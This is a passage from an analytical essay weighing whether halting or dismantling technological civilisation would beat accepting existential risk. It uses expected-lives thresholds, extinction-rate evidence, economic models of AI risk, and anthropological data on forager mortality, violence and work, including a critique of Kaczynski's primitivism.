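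This rule does not depend on the chance that an attempt to halt succeeds, although a permanent worldwide halt would be very hard to achieve. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, and that if it fails the world carries on with the same chance s as before. Trying is then worth q × V_H + (1 − q) × s × V_T. For any q above zero, this exceeds s × V_T exactly when V_H does. Similarly, someone deciding whether £10 is a good price for her lottery ticket does not need to know how likely she is to find a buyer.

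This holds only if failed attempts are harmless, and they might not be. Cautious countries could give up their research and leave the field to reckless ones, or a half-finished dismantling could start wars. If failure lowers the chance of survival from s to s′, trying is worthwhile only if

V_H / V_T > s + (s − s′)(1 − q)/q.

If failure would cut s by a tenth and the attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding, V_H / V_T must exceed 1.9 × s. If the chance is one in a hundred, the ratio must exceed 10.9 × s, about eleven times what the simple rule requires. A failed attempt could also do some good, for example by leaving treaties behind. The last term is then negative, and trying might be worthwhile even if the halt itself would not be.

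Assigning catastrophe a value of zero is right for extinction, but some existential catastrophes leave survivors. After a collapse without recovery, people would live much as they would after a deliberate dismantling, so halting to avoid that outcome gains almost nothing. Other outcomes could be worse than extinction. If some technological futures would be as bad as the good ones are good, and for as many people, halting is the better bet whenever the bad futures are at least as likely as the good ones, even if V_H is small. This argument depends on preventing suffering on a vast scale, and it would need separate evidence that such futures are likely.

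### Counting lives

To put numbers on V_H and V_T, we need a way to measure a future's value. In Bostrom's simplest framework, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Not everyone thinks value adds up like this, but longtermists usually describe the stakes this way, so it is a fair test of an argument that borrows their premise.

Suppose that after a halt ten million people live by foraging for a million years, with an average lifespan of 35 years because many children die. That makes about 3 × 10^11 lives, more than twice the number of people born so far. If 500 million people farm instead, roughly the world's population in 1500, there are about 1.4 × 10^13 lives. Bostrom's figure for a technological civilisation that never leaves Earth is 10^16 lives. Halting would therefore be expected to produce more lives only if catastrophe were more than about 99.997 per cent likely in the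 foraging case, or 99.86 per cent in the farming case.

Very few people claim to be that sure. Even if catastrophe were 95 per cent likely, s would be 35 times too high for farming to be the better bet, and about 1,750 times too high for foraging.

The threshold falls almost to zero if people might settle space. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of human life, or about 10^32 lives of a hundred years each. If future minds could run on computers, his lower bound rises to 10^52 lives.

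| Technological future, if it goes well | Lives | Foraging wins if s is below | Farming wins if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people for a million years | 1.3 × 10^14 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1 billion people for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 0.003% | 0.14% |
| Biological humans across reachable space | 10^32 | 3 × 10^-21 | 1.4 × 10^-19 |
| Minds on computers across reachable space | 10^52 | 3 × 10^-41 | 1.4 × 10^-39 |

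Bostrom's Earth-bound civilisation lasts a thousand times as long as the halted one, which accounts for most of its advantage. The top row makes the comparison more even by assuming that both last a million years and that technology supports ten billion people who live for 75 years each. Farming is then the better bet if the chance of catastrophe is above 89 per cent, but for foraging the threshold is still 99.8 per cent.

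A freeze would keep far more people alive than dismantling, but it would also leave nuclear weapons in place. If eight billion people kept present technology and nuclear war was their only existential danger, at Ord's estimate of one in a thousand per century, they would last 100,000 years on average. That makes about 10^13 lives, slightly fewer than the farmers would have, so the threshold is about the same.

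The deaths in the transition should be subtracted from V_H, but they barely change it. Eight billion deaths are less than 3 per cent of the foragers' total and less than 0.1 per cent of the farmers'. A method that treats the death of nearly everyone alive as negligible may be missing something important, and this doubt applies equally when longtermists use the method to argue for carrying on.

### How long would a halted humanity last?

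The thresholds are proportional to the million-year figure, so it matters whether that figure is reasonable. The best evidence is how long people have survived without advanced technology. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed a constant yearly risk μ of extinction from natural causes, which makes the chance of lasting t years e^(−μt). They asked which values of μ were compatible with how long humans have survived.

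*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so a risk that high is unlikely but possible. Applying the same one-in-ten threshold to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year.

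These are upper bounds, so the real risk could be much smaller. A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would give humanity another 870,000 years on average. The record of our own species alone is much weaker evidence. It cannot rule out an average of only 87,000 more years, which would cut the number of forager lives by more than a factor of ten.

This method may be biased, because only a species that survived can look back on its record, so any observer might find a long one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which people need time to become capable of science. If the risk had been high, the lineages that survived long enough to do science would mostly have been those that got there unusually fast, and they would be looking back on a short record. In their simplest model, the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to arise. It becomes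 severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to arrive. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

The fossils of other species suggest similar lifespans. One high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which implies an average lifespan of about 560,000 years per species. Another estimate, for the past 66 million years, is 0.4, which implies 2.5 million years. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. A halt would remove some of this protection by reducing the population.

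A million years therefore looks about right, though it could be too low. A species' line continues when it evolves into another species, and Bostrom counts any intelligent descendants as part of humanity's future. The upper limit is how long the Earth stays habitable, which Bostrom, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, assumes will be at least another billion years. If the foragers lasted that long, foraging would be the better bet at any s below about 3 per cent. Farming for that long would produce more lives than Bostrom's technological civilisation, so it would be the better bet whatever the value of s. The farming result is partly due to counting a 35-year life as equal to a hundred-year one. If we counted years of life instead, farming would be the better bet only if s were below a half.

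People without advanced technology could not safely count on surviving for a billion years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. At that rate, they would face more than thirty in a billion years. Even with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, they would have only about a 3 per cent chance of surviving them all. A technological civilisation might deflect asteroids, but it could do little about some other causes of mass extinction.

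The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined since prehistory, so they apply best to a return to foraging and least well to a technological freeze. They also apply only if the halt lasts. If people rebuilt industry after ten thousand years, they would face the risks of technology again.

### If the danger never passes

So far V_T has been the value of a technological civilisation that escapes danger altogether. An advocate of halting can reply that no such future is available, because a civilisation that keeps inventing things will keep running risks. The advocate can cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the higher we think the risk is, and the longer we expect it to last, the less future there is to lose.

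In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century that people survive is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

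If Ord's one-in-six risk recurs every century, the technological future has an expected length of five centuries. A population of ten billion people who each live 75 years produces about 1.3 × 10^10 lives per century, or about 7 × 10^10 over five centuries. The foragers would have four times as many in their million years, and the farmers about two hundred times as many. In this model, foraging beats technology if the risk stays above about 4.5 per cent per century, and farming does if it stays above about 0.1 per cent, so halting can be the better bet even if disaster is not close.

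Thorstad aims to show that reducing the risk in our own century is less valuable than longtermists suppose, and he does not discuss halting. He does consider an action that cuts the risk in every century by a fraction f. Its value is [f/(1 − f)] × v/r, which grows without limit as f approaches 1, but he knows of no proposal that could eliminate the risk for all time. A permanent halt is an attempt at something close to this. But a halt also reduces v, so when the risks are small it is the better bet only if it cuts the risk by a larger factor than it cuts the value of a century.

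The picture changes again if the danger is confined to a short period. Suppose the risk is one in six per century for N centuries and then falls to one in ten thousand, which is Ord's figure for all natural risks together:

| Length of the dangerous period | Expected value in centuries | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 centuries | 5,800 | 8 × 10^13 |
| 10 centuries | 1,600 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 20 centuries | 270 | 4 × 10^12 |
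| 50 centuries | 6 | 8 × 10^10 |
| For ever | 5 | 7 × 10^10 |

Farming, with 1.4 × 10^13 lives, becomes the better bet once the danger lasts longer than about twelve centuries, and foraging, with 3 × 10^11 lives, once it lasts longer than about thirty-five centuries.

Thorstad examines three reasons for thinking that the period of danger is likely to be short and finds none of them convincing. Ord and Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad objects that they do not explain how this would reduce the risk as much as they need. If all nations united, for example, they would have a stronger reason to protect humanity as a whole, but some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so their stake would grow at most twentyfold.

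Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a better argument, using a model of a society that divides its effort between consumption and safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas most people who expect catastrophe blame new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth may be able to deflect one towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

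The third reason is space settlement. It would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would help much against an engineered disease or a hostile artificial intelligence, either of which could reach Mars too.

He deliberately sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period. This is a large gap, since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of existential risk this century, and at least some of that is transition risk.

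An advocate of halting needs to establish that the danger will last a long time, but the objections show only that nobody has established that it will be short. If there were just a 1 per cent chance that the danger ended within three centuries, and it otherwise lasted for ever, the technological future would be worth about 63 centuries, three times as much as foraging. The chance would have to be about 18 per cent for the technological future to beat farming, and it is much less obvious that it is that high. Persistent risk is therefore a serious argument for returning to farming but a poor one for returning to foraging, at least if the technological future would last about a million years. If it would last Bostrom's billion years, even a very small chance of reaching safety would outweigh both.

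The model also assumes that later centuries are worth no more than the present one. If the Nth century were worth N times as much as the first, a future with a permanent one-in-six risk per century would still be worth 30 times as much as the present century, which is more than foraging offers. If value grew with the square of N, the future would be worth 330 times as much, which is still less than farming offers. Thorstad doubts that such growth would continue, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

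### Small chances and uncertain ones

The largest values of V_T lead to conclusions many people will find absurd. Suppose a gamble had a one-in-a-million chance of settling space and producing 10^32 lives, and otherwise everyone would die. In expected lives, this gamble is worth about seven trillion times as much as a guaranteed million years of farming. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of astronomical gains dominate a decision. An advocate of halting can say that people should ignore chances that small and take the million years.

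It is reasonable to ignore tiny chances, but hard to justify ignoring a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, or even a 1 per cent chance, when people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Somebody who ignores tiny chances also has no reason to pursue a halt, because the chance that one more person or movement will bring about a permanent worldwide halt is surely tiny.

A more cautious advocate cannot justify halting by choosing the option with the less bad worst case, because extinction is the worst case either way. A halted humanity could still die out in a pandemic or after an asteroid strike. Bostrom makes a similar objection to using this principle for existential risk in general. Since nobody can eliminate the risk, following the principle would mean acting as though extinction were coming and enjoying ourselves in the meantime.

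Another difficulty is that nobody knows s precisely enough to apply thresholds like 0.0014. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists public estimates of the chance that AI will end in disaster, ranging from below 0.01 per cent (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95 per cent (Yudkowsky). When informed people disagree this much, it is hard to see how anyone could tell an s of 0.01 from an s of 0.0001, yet farming is the better bet only at the second.

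This favours carrying on. Bostrom, following Ord and two colleagues, points out that when an analysis gives an extremely low probability, the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis may be much greater than that probability. They had in mind scientists' assurances that some disaster would not happen, but the point applies equally to assurances that one will. Suppose an argument, if sound, puts s at one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and s would be 50 per cent if it were, then s is about 0.5 per cent, which is more than three times too high to justify farming. Farming would be justified only if we were more than 99.7 per cent sure of the argument, and none of the arguments for near-certain catastrophe deserves that much confidence.

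The advocate can fairly reply that V_T is just as uncertain. Nobody knows whether people will ever settle other star systems, or whether minds on computers would be conscious. But this uncertainty does not lower V_T much. As long as there is a 1 per cent chance that 10^32 lives are possible, the expected number of lives is at least 10^30. To avoid such a large V_T, the advocate has to reject adding up value across lives, or cap the value that any future can have.

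### Two economic models

Growiec and Prettner do the latter, and reach almost the opposite conclusion about how much risk is acceptable. They imagine a benevolent planner who must decide whether to allow AI that can do all economically valuable work and would take over the main decisions. If this goes well, the economy grows by 30 per cent a year. Without it, growth continues at 1.75 per cent. The value of consuming an amount C is

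u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where a higher θ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. Welfare is the sum of this value over all future time, with later years discounted at a rate ρ:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C₀e^(gt)) dt,

where C₀ is consumption today and g is the growth rate. Call welfare W_0 without the AI and W_A with an AI that is safe. If the AI would kill everyone at once with probability p, the planner should allow it only if (1 − p) × W_A is greater than W_0. This is the rule for halting again, with W_0 as V_H and W_A as V_T.

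The risk the planner should accept depends almost entirely on θ. With ρ at 3 per cent, the planner should accept up to a 45 per cent risk of extinction if θ is 1, but only 0.28 per cent if θ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and about 0.001 per cent if θ is 2. If θ is 0.7, the planner should accept any risk short of certainty. The acceptable risk is so low when θ is well above 1 because there is then a ceiling on how good life can get, which is 2 when θ is 1.5. In the model, people today are already very close to that ceiling, so even enormous wealth would add little compared with what extinction would take away.

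The 0.28 per cent figure would be a strong argument for giving up this kind of AI, but it depends heavily on how far above subsistence people live today. Value is zero at the subsistence level, and the published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. If they consumed 50 times the subsistence amount, the same formula would make a risk of about 9 per cent acceptable.

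The discount rate matters too. At 3 per cent a year, everything after the first 196 years has about 0.28 per cent of the total weight. The planner would therefore accept the certain extinction of humanity in 196 years as readily as a 0.28 per cent risk of it today. Neither a longtermist nor an advocate of halting who wants to protect the distant future could agree to that.

The model also compares AI with a narrow halt, in which the world gives up one technology and otherwise continues to grow, but we can apply the same formula to dismantling. If everyone went back to farming at twice the subsistence level, welfare per person would be about 29 per cent of its level with safe AI, so dismantling would be the better bet once immediate extinction was more than 71 per cent likely. This is far below the 99.86 per cent that came from counting lives, because the formula ignores both the number of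 people and nearly everything after the first two centuries. It also leaves out the deaths in the transition, which would no longer be negligible with the future discounted so steeply.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) considers the much milder option of pausing all science for one year. He worries that science will soon allow small groups to engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. A pause would delay the start of this dangerous period by a year, but it would also delay the benefits of science.

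He begins with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. If the dangerous period starts a year earlier, each of them faces an extra chance d of dying, so if a whole life is worth U, the cost of a year of science is 2dU. The benefits take longer to arrive and go only to the grandchild, whose life becomes better by a fraction x because of higher income and by a fraction y because of better health. The two sides balance when

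d* = (x + y)/2.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 per cent, which makes x about 0.125 per cent. He attributes a little over half of the recent rise in life expectancy to science, which makes y about 0.26 per cent. The break-even risk is therefore about 0.2 per cent a year.

His full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each future year:

V = Σ [p^t n(t)u(t) + (1 − p^t) n̂(t)û(t)].

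Here n(t) is the number of people in year t and u(t) is the value of a year of life to each of them, which rises with the logarithm of income. He sets p at 0.98 because he assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that AI, a disaster or some other upheaval changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. The terms with hats describe the world after such an upheaval. At first he assumes the pause does not affect that world, so those terms cancel out. In his preferred version, the break-even risk is 0.12 per cent a year.

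He estimates the actual risk from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of death of about 0.002 per cent a year, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply about 0.04 per cent. Both are well below the break-even level, so on these figures science should continue. But there were only 14 biosecurity experts, and the forecasts are now four years old.

The result is less clear when he includes extinction. The experts' forecasts imply a risk of extinction from engineered viruses of about 0.02 per cent a year, 140 times the superforecasters' figure. If the experts are right, in one version of the model faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold would be far higher if the superforecasters are right, perhaps 14,000 years if it rises in proportion as the risk falls.

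Someone who expects a billion good years would pass either test and should therefore want the pause, provided that it shortens the dangerous period. But both groups' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of a major engineered pandemic will be lower after 2050 than in the two decades before. If science causes that drop, a pause would prolong the danger.

But a person with such high hopes for the future has the strongest reason to reject a permanent halt. Bostrom regards even a delay of several million years as small compared with what a mature civilisation could achieve. By his count for the Earth alone, a one-year pause would lose about a billionth of the future, while a permanent return to farming would lose 99.86 per cent of it.

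## Would a future without advanced technology be worth having?

Counting lives treats a forager's life as worth the same as anyone else's. Whether that is fair depends on how people live without advanced technology and on what makes a future good. People who disagree about what makes a future good can read the same evidence and come to opposite conclusions about a halt. Premise (3) can be true even if the halted future is worse than the present, but if many of the lives in that future would be wretched, it is not obvious that having more of them is better than having none.

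### Birth and death

Before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, collected death rates from 20 hunter-gatherer and 43 historical populations. They estimated that about 27 per cent of infants died in their first year and 47.5 per cent of children died before adulthood. Farming made little difference. According to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), 49 per cent of forager children died, compared with 40 per cent in Sweden between 1750 and 1780, about 45 per cent in France and about half in Bavaria. Worldwide, one in four children still died in 1950, compared with about 4 per cent now.

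The forager figures come almost entirely from groups that anthropologists have studied in modern times, often on marginal land. Volk and Atkinson left out groups whose death rates modern food or medicine had significantly changed, but they could not correct for the land. The figure for their one prehistoric forager site, Indian Knoll in Kentucky, is higher, at 56 per cent, but it comes from skeletons, which can be a misleading guide to death rates. *Prehistoric moms cared for kids better than we thought* (2021) reports an Australian National University finding that large numbers of dead babies in ancient burials reflect how many were born, not how likely each was to die.

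This is a fair warning about cemetery evidence, but it does not make a low death rate likely. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, the world's population grew by only about 0.04 per cent a year. Our World in Data points out that it would have doubled every generation if each couple had raised four children. If women had many babies and the population hardly grew, a great many of those babies must have died before they could become parents.

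The best evidence on adults is in Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*. They used records of about 2,700 people and 800 deaths from five foraging peoples with little or no access to modern medicine: the !Kung and Hadza of Africa, the Ache and Hiwi of South America, and the Agta of the Philippines. They compared these with peoples who combine foraging with small-scale farming, and with eighteenth-century Sweden:

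| Population | Reach age 15 | Reach age 45 | Further years expected at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 57% | 36% | 20.7 |
| Forager-farmers | 64% | 39% | 19.8 |
| Sweden, 1751–59 | 60% | 43% | 20.0 |

Life expectancy at birth in the five foraging groups ranged from 21 to 37 years, but among those who reached adulthood, the most common age of death was about 72, and many people worked vigorously through their sixties. Still, more than a third of 15-year-olds died before 45, and only about a quarter of adult deaths came at or after that most common age. Compared with the United States in 2002, death rates were more than 30 times as high in infancy, over 100 times as high in early childhood and three times as high at 70.

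More recent studies of other foragers give a similar picture. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* estimates life expectancy at birth at 27.6 years for women and 21.1 for men. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that, among about a thousand Agta studied in 2013 and 2014, 19 per cent of children died before their first birthday. By then these Agta also farmed a little, traded and worked for wages. Contact with industrial society does not by itself reduce child deaths. The !Kung and the Ache lived much longer after they settled, with life expectancies of about 50, but Agta who became landless peasants did no better than their foraging ancestors.

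A society that dismantled its industry might do better than any of these groups, because its people could remember why they fall ill. Illness caused 70 per cent of the 3,328 deaths whose causes Gurven and Kaplan compiled. People can boil water, wash their hands and keep sewage away from wells without electricity, but antibiotics and most vaccines require industry. Some of the improvement would therefore be lost, and nobody knows how much. But the more science people kept, the easier it would be to rebuild what they had given up.

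A freeze would avoid nearly all of this harm. It would give up cures that nobody has discovered yet, but it would not bring back the death rates of 1750. Several countries have already cut the share of children who die before age 15 to about 0.3 per cent, whereas in Niger the figure is 15 per cent. Much of that gap could close without new inventions if people in poor countries got the medicine and sanitation that people in rich countries already have.

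### Violence

Researchers disagree much more about how violent foragers are, and levels of violence vary enormously between groups. In Gurven and Kaplan's sample, which includes some settled and farming peoples, violence caused about one death in eight where the data were good. It caused 3 per cent of deaths among the Hadza, 30 per cent among the Hiwi and 55 per cent among the Ache while they lived in the forest. Today, murder and war together cause roughly 1 per cent of deaths worldwide.

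Much of the killing behind the Ache figure was of infants and children, and some was in skirmishes with rural Paraguayans, which would not happen in a world of foragers. After the Ache settled, the share fell to 4 per cent, and Gurven and Kaplan attribute the fall largely to missionaries and the state. But *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* suggests that the violent Hiwi may resemble our Paleolithic ancestors more than the better-known peoples who mostly die of disease do.

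Researchers also disagree about how common war was before agriculture, partly because they define war differently and partly because governments had often suppressed fighting before anthropologists arrived. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* concludes from surveys of the evidence that mobile foragers do wage war, though its frequency and severity vary. Most killings may happen within communities. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* cites a review of 21 societies in which such violence accounted for 56 per cent of the deaths and violence between communities for 38 per cent.

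Skeletons from northern Chile suggest that such violence can last a very long time. The people of the Atacama coast fished, hunted and gathered for 10,000 years without a strong central authority, and *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* describes violence there as endemic throughout. Its chemical evidence indicates that the fights were mostly among local people. Small societies do have ways of keeping the peace, though these evidently work better in some places than in others. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* mentions mediation by leaders, healing dances, and families who choose to blame a killing on drink or madness so that they need not avenge it.

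### Work and contentment

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins gave foraging its most famous defence in "The Original Affluent Society". He argued that people can be affluent by wanting little as well as by producing much, and that foragers satisfied their few wants with very little work. His best-known example was the !Kung of the Dobe region in southern Africa. Using fieldwork by Richard Lee, he estimated that they worked about 15 hours a week.

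One of his harshest critics, Kaczynski, is himself an enemy of industrial society. *The Truth About Primitive Life* (Kaczynski, 2008) set out to disprove the idea, popular among anarcho-primitivists, that foragers lived in leisure, equality and peace. Kaczynski pointed out that the 15 hours covered only hunting and gathering. When Lee counted all necessary work, including preparing food and fetching firewood, he got more than 40 hours a week. Even that may be too low, because Lee left out child care and may have visited in the easiest season. Other foragers worked harder. The Siriono of Bolivia, who also planted a few crops, spent about half their waking time hunting and foraging, and Kaczynski reckoned that their full working week was far longer than 60 hours. He was writing in prison without access to a library, and he took Lee's figures from another anthropologist's summary.

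This refutes the claim that foragers worked 15 hours a week, but it does not show that they work more than we do. The 40 hours of a full-time job exclude cooking, cleaning, shopping and child care, whereas the forager's 40 hours include cooking. If we count both in the same way, many people with full-time jobs work longer than the !Kung did. Sahlins also reported that two Australian groups worked about 26 and 36 hours a week, including preparing food and repairing weapons, although the first group had no children to feed. Nobody timed medieval farmers, so comparisons with them are even less certain.

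Long hours are a weak objection by Kaczynski's own standards, because he thought people need to work for things that matter to them. His essay ends by praising nomadic foragers, who he believed had more personal autonomy than modern people in some critically important respects, suffered less from chronic stress and depression, and were more satisfied with their lives. He may be right, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Surveys of happiness in small-scale societies cannot include the children who died. *Happy just because* surveyed three such societies, all Indigenous, but the people of one, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, now live mainly in permanent villages with schools, and many sell crops or work for wages.

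Some evidence comes from people who tried both ways of life. *The Truth About The Truth About Primitive Life*, Darren Allen's reply to Kaczynski's essay, cites Benjamin Franklin's remark that people who had lived a primitive life became disgusted with civilisation and escaped back to the woods. This suggests such a life could be very attractive to those who had survived childhood and found a place in it. It is much weaker evidence of how people who grew up with dentists and central heating would feel about losing them.

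Most of these lives seem to have been worth living. People who reached adulthood could expect decades of reasonable health among family and friends. But the life of a baby who dies of diarrhoea may hold little besides suffering. If 47.5 per cent of children died, the figures used earlier for a million years of farming imply more than six trillion child deaths, and counting lives would treat each of those short lives as a benefit.

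### Humanity's potential

Ord agrees with Bostrom that permanently freezing technology would probably be an existential catastrophe. This classification does not refute the case for halting, because some existential catastrophes leave more of value than others. Suppose that a successful technological future is worth 10,000 units, a halted future 10, and extinction 0. The halt and extinction would each destroy at least 99.9 per cent of what humanity could have achieved, so both would count as existential catastrophes. But the halt would leave 10 units, which might be a million years of human life, about five times as long as our species has existed. If the technological future were unavailable, it would be perverse to reject those 10 units just because a halt and extinction are both classed as existential catastrophes.

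Permanence creates a problem for advocates of a halt. If humanity could later restart technological development, it would keep both its potential and the danger, and an irreversible halt would remove the danger only by permanently giving up that potential. A reversible halt could still be worthwhile if people used the time to become wiser, but it would then be a long pause, justified on different grounds.

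An advocate of halting could also question whether so much of humanity's potential lies in large numbers and advanced machines, since Homer and Confucius lived without either. If what matters most is that there are people who love each other, make music and try to understand the world, then 500 million farmers might preserve most of it, and the next trillion people would add less than the first. This view is reasonable, but it is not the longtermists' view, and an advocate who adopts it can no longer rely on their claim that extinction is so terrible because of the enormous number of people who would never live.

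### People alive now

On a person-affecting view, we should do what is best for people who already exist, and it is no loss to anyone if future generations are never born. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this implies for a narrow halt to superintelligent AI. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that it cures ageing, and that everybody then faces the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If building it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

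(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day as things are.

His more general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The threshold depends heavily on the benefits. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to 33. Even with the full 1,400 years, discounting future years at 3 per cent a year brings it down to about 44 per cent, because most of the extra life is far away.

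In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless regards the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance, all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

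The person-affecting view supports a general halt even less than these thresholds suggest. It gives no weight to the million years of foraging or farming that would follow, which account for most of a halt's value. It also gives people no reason to prevent a catastrophe that would happen after everyone now alive has died. Even if technology were certain to destroy humanity in 200 years, people should, on this view, carry on and enjoy its benefits. The case for halting holds only if the catastrophe is both very likely and close. Even then, a freeze would be far better than dismantling, which would cut short the lives of many of the people it was meant to protect.

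Few people hold a purely person-affecting view. Most of us care whether our grandchildren will have grandchildren, even though those descendants do not exist yet. But it is hard to believe that people alive now count for almost nothing in the total, and person-affecting views at least explain why.

### Preventing suffering

People who think preventing suffering matters most have a reason to halt technological civilisation even if extinction would not be bad. If people settled other star systems, they might take cruelty with them, or create vast numbers of conscious machines that suffer. Philosophers call these possibilities s-risks. A halt that kept humanity on Earth would prevent them. Dismantling industry would also end factory farming, which raises most of the more than 80 billion land animals that people now kill for food every year.

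A halted world would also contain a great deal of suffering. With fewer people, there would probably be more wild animals, many of which starve or are eaten soon after birth, and a foraging society could do little to help them. The forum discussion *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* includes the suggestion that an advanced civilisation might go on "cosmic rescue missions" to end suffering on other worlds too. One reply there is that humanity might be too cruel or indifferent to try, or might never be capable of it. Factory farming makes that doubt reasonable. But a permanent halt would certainly rule out any rescue, while the s-risks are only possible.

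A purely suffering-focused view also fits badly with premise (3), which assumes that a halted future is better than extinction. Someone who counts only suffering would have to consider a million years of child deaths and physical pain worse than an empty world. They might still prefer a halted future to a technological one full of misery, but not because halting would save humanity.

Hardly anyone who holds suffering-focused views recommends bringing about extinction. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* notes that most suffering-focused thinkers reject the idea, citing the complexity of the consequences, the value of cooperation and nonviolence, and the animals whom nobody would be left to help. Conflict and carelessly built AI also increase the risk of both extinction and vast suffering. On this view, it makes more sense to reduce those dangers directly than to hope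 that halting technological civilisation would leave the world with less suffering overall.

### Autonomy, wildness and struggle

Primitivists want people to govern themselves, live among wild nature and struggle for things they need. A count of life-years leaves these out. Kaczynski granted in the first paragraph of his manifesto that industry had greatly increased life expectancy in rich countries, but still called its consequences a disaster. If he was right about what matters, a halted future would be better than both extinction and the present.

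The philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski reached this conclusion by applying different standards to the two ways of life, dwelling on the harms technology causes and hardly counting those it prevents. For example, Kaczynski conceded that "primitive man" is powerless against disease, but replied that "he can accept the risk of disease stoically". Moen asks why people in industrial societies can't be equally stoical about pollution and bureaucracy. Kaczynski's only answer was that disease is part of the nature of things and nobody's fault, whereas technology's harms are imposed.

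Moen finds the same asymmetry throughout Kaczynski's argument. Kaczynski worried that we depend on power stations that might fail, but not that farmers depended on rain that might not come. He objected to oppression by officials but not by the tribe, and to tedious work in offices but not in fields. He admitted that people may legally go and live in the wild, as he had done himself, but said that the opportunity was worthless because society had given it to them. Moen argues that industrial society could not meet these standards whatever it did.

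The conclusion depends on the asymmetry. If technology's benefits are worth almost nothing and life without it contains almost nothing bad, people have nothing to lose by destroying industrial society. Moen compares this to escaping from a concentration camp, where an attempt can be worth making even if it will probably fail and cause much suffering. That would explain why Kaczynski recommended a revolution even though his own view of how unpredictable societies are gave him little reason to expect it to succeed. But he never argued for these standards or even stated them openly.

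Kaczynski's distinction between what nature does to us and what other people impose on us may have some merit. A respectable tradition in political philosophy treats being subject to another person's will as a special kind of harm. A prisoner and someone trapped by a snowdrift may be equally unable to leave, but only the prisoner has been wronged. Moen replies that this difference matters if we are assigning blame, but that Kaczynski was comparing how well people live.

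I would not be enough to answer Moen in any case, because people dominated each other long before there were machines.

Kaczynski's own essay on primitive life reports wife-beating and fighting among the Mbuti of central Africa. If domination is the special harm, we have to count it wherever it happens, so the distinction between special and ordinary harms no longer matches the one between technology and nature.

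Child mortality is a problem even for somebody who cares only about autonomy. A child who dies at two never governs herself or struggles for a goal of her own. If more than four in ten people die before they are 15, they never get the great freedom that this way of life offers adults. A primitivist could answer that freedom for some is worth more than comfortable dependence for all, but would need to defend that openly.

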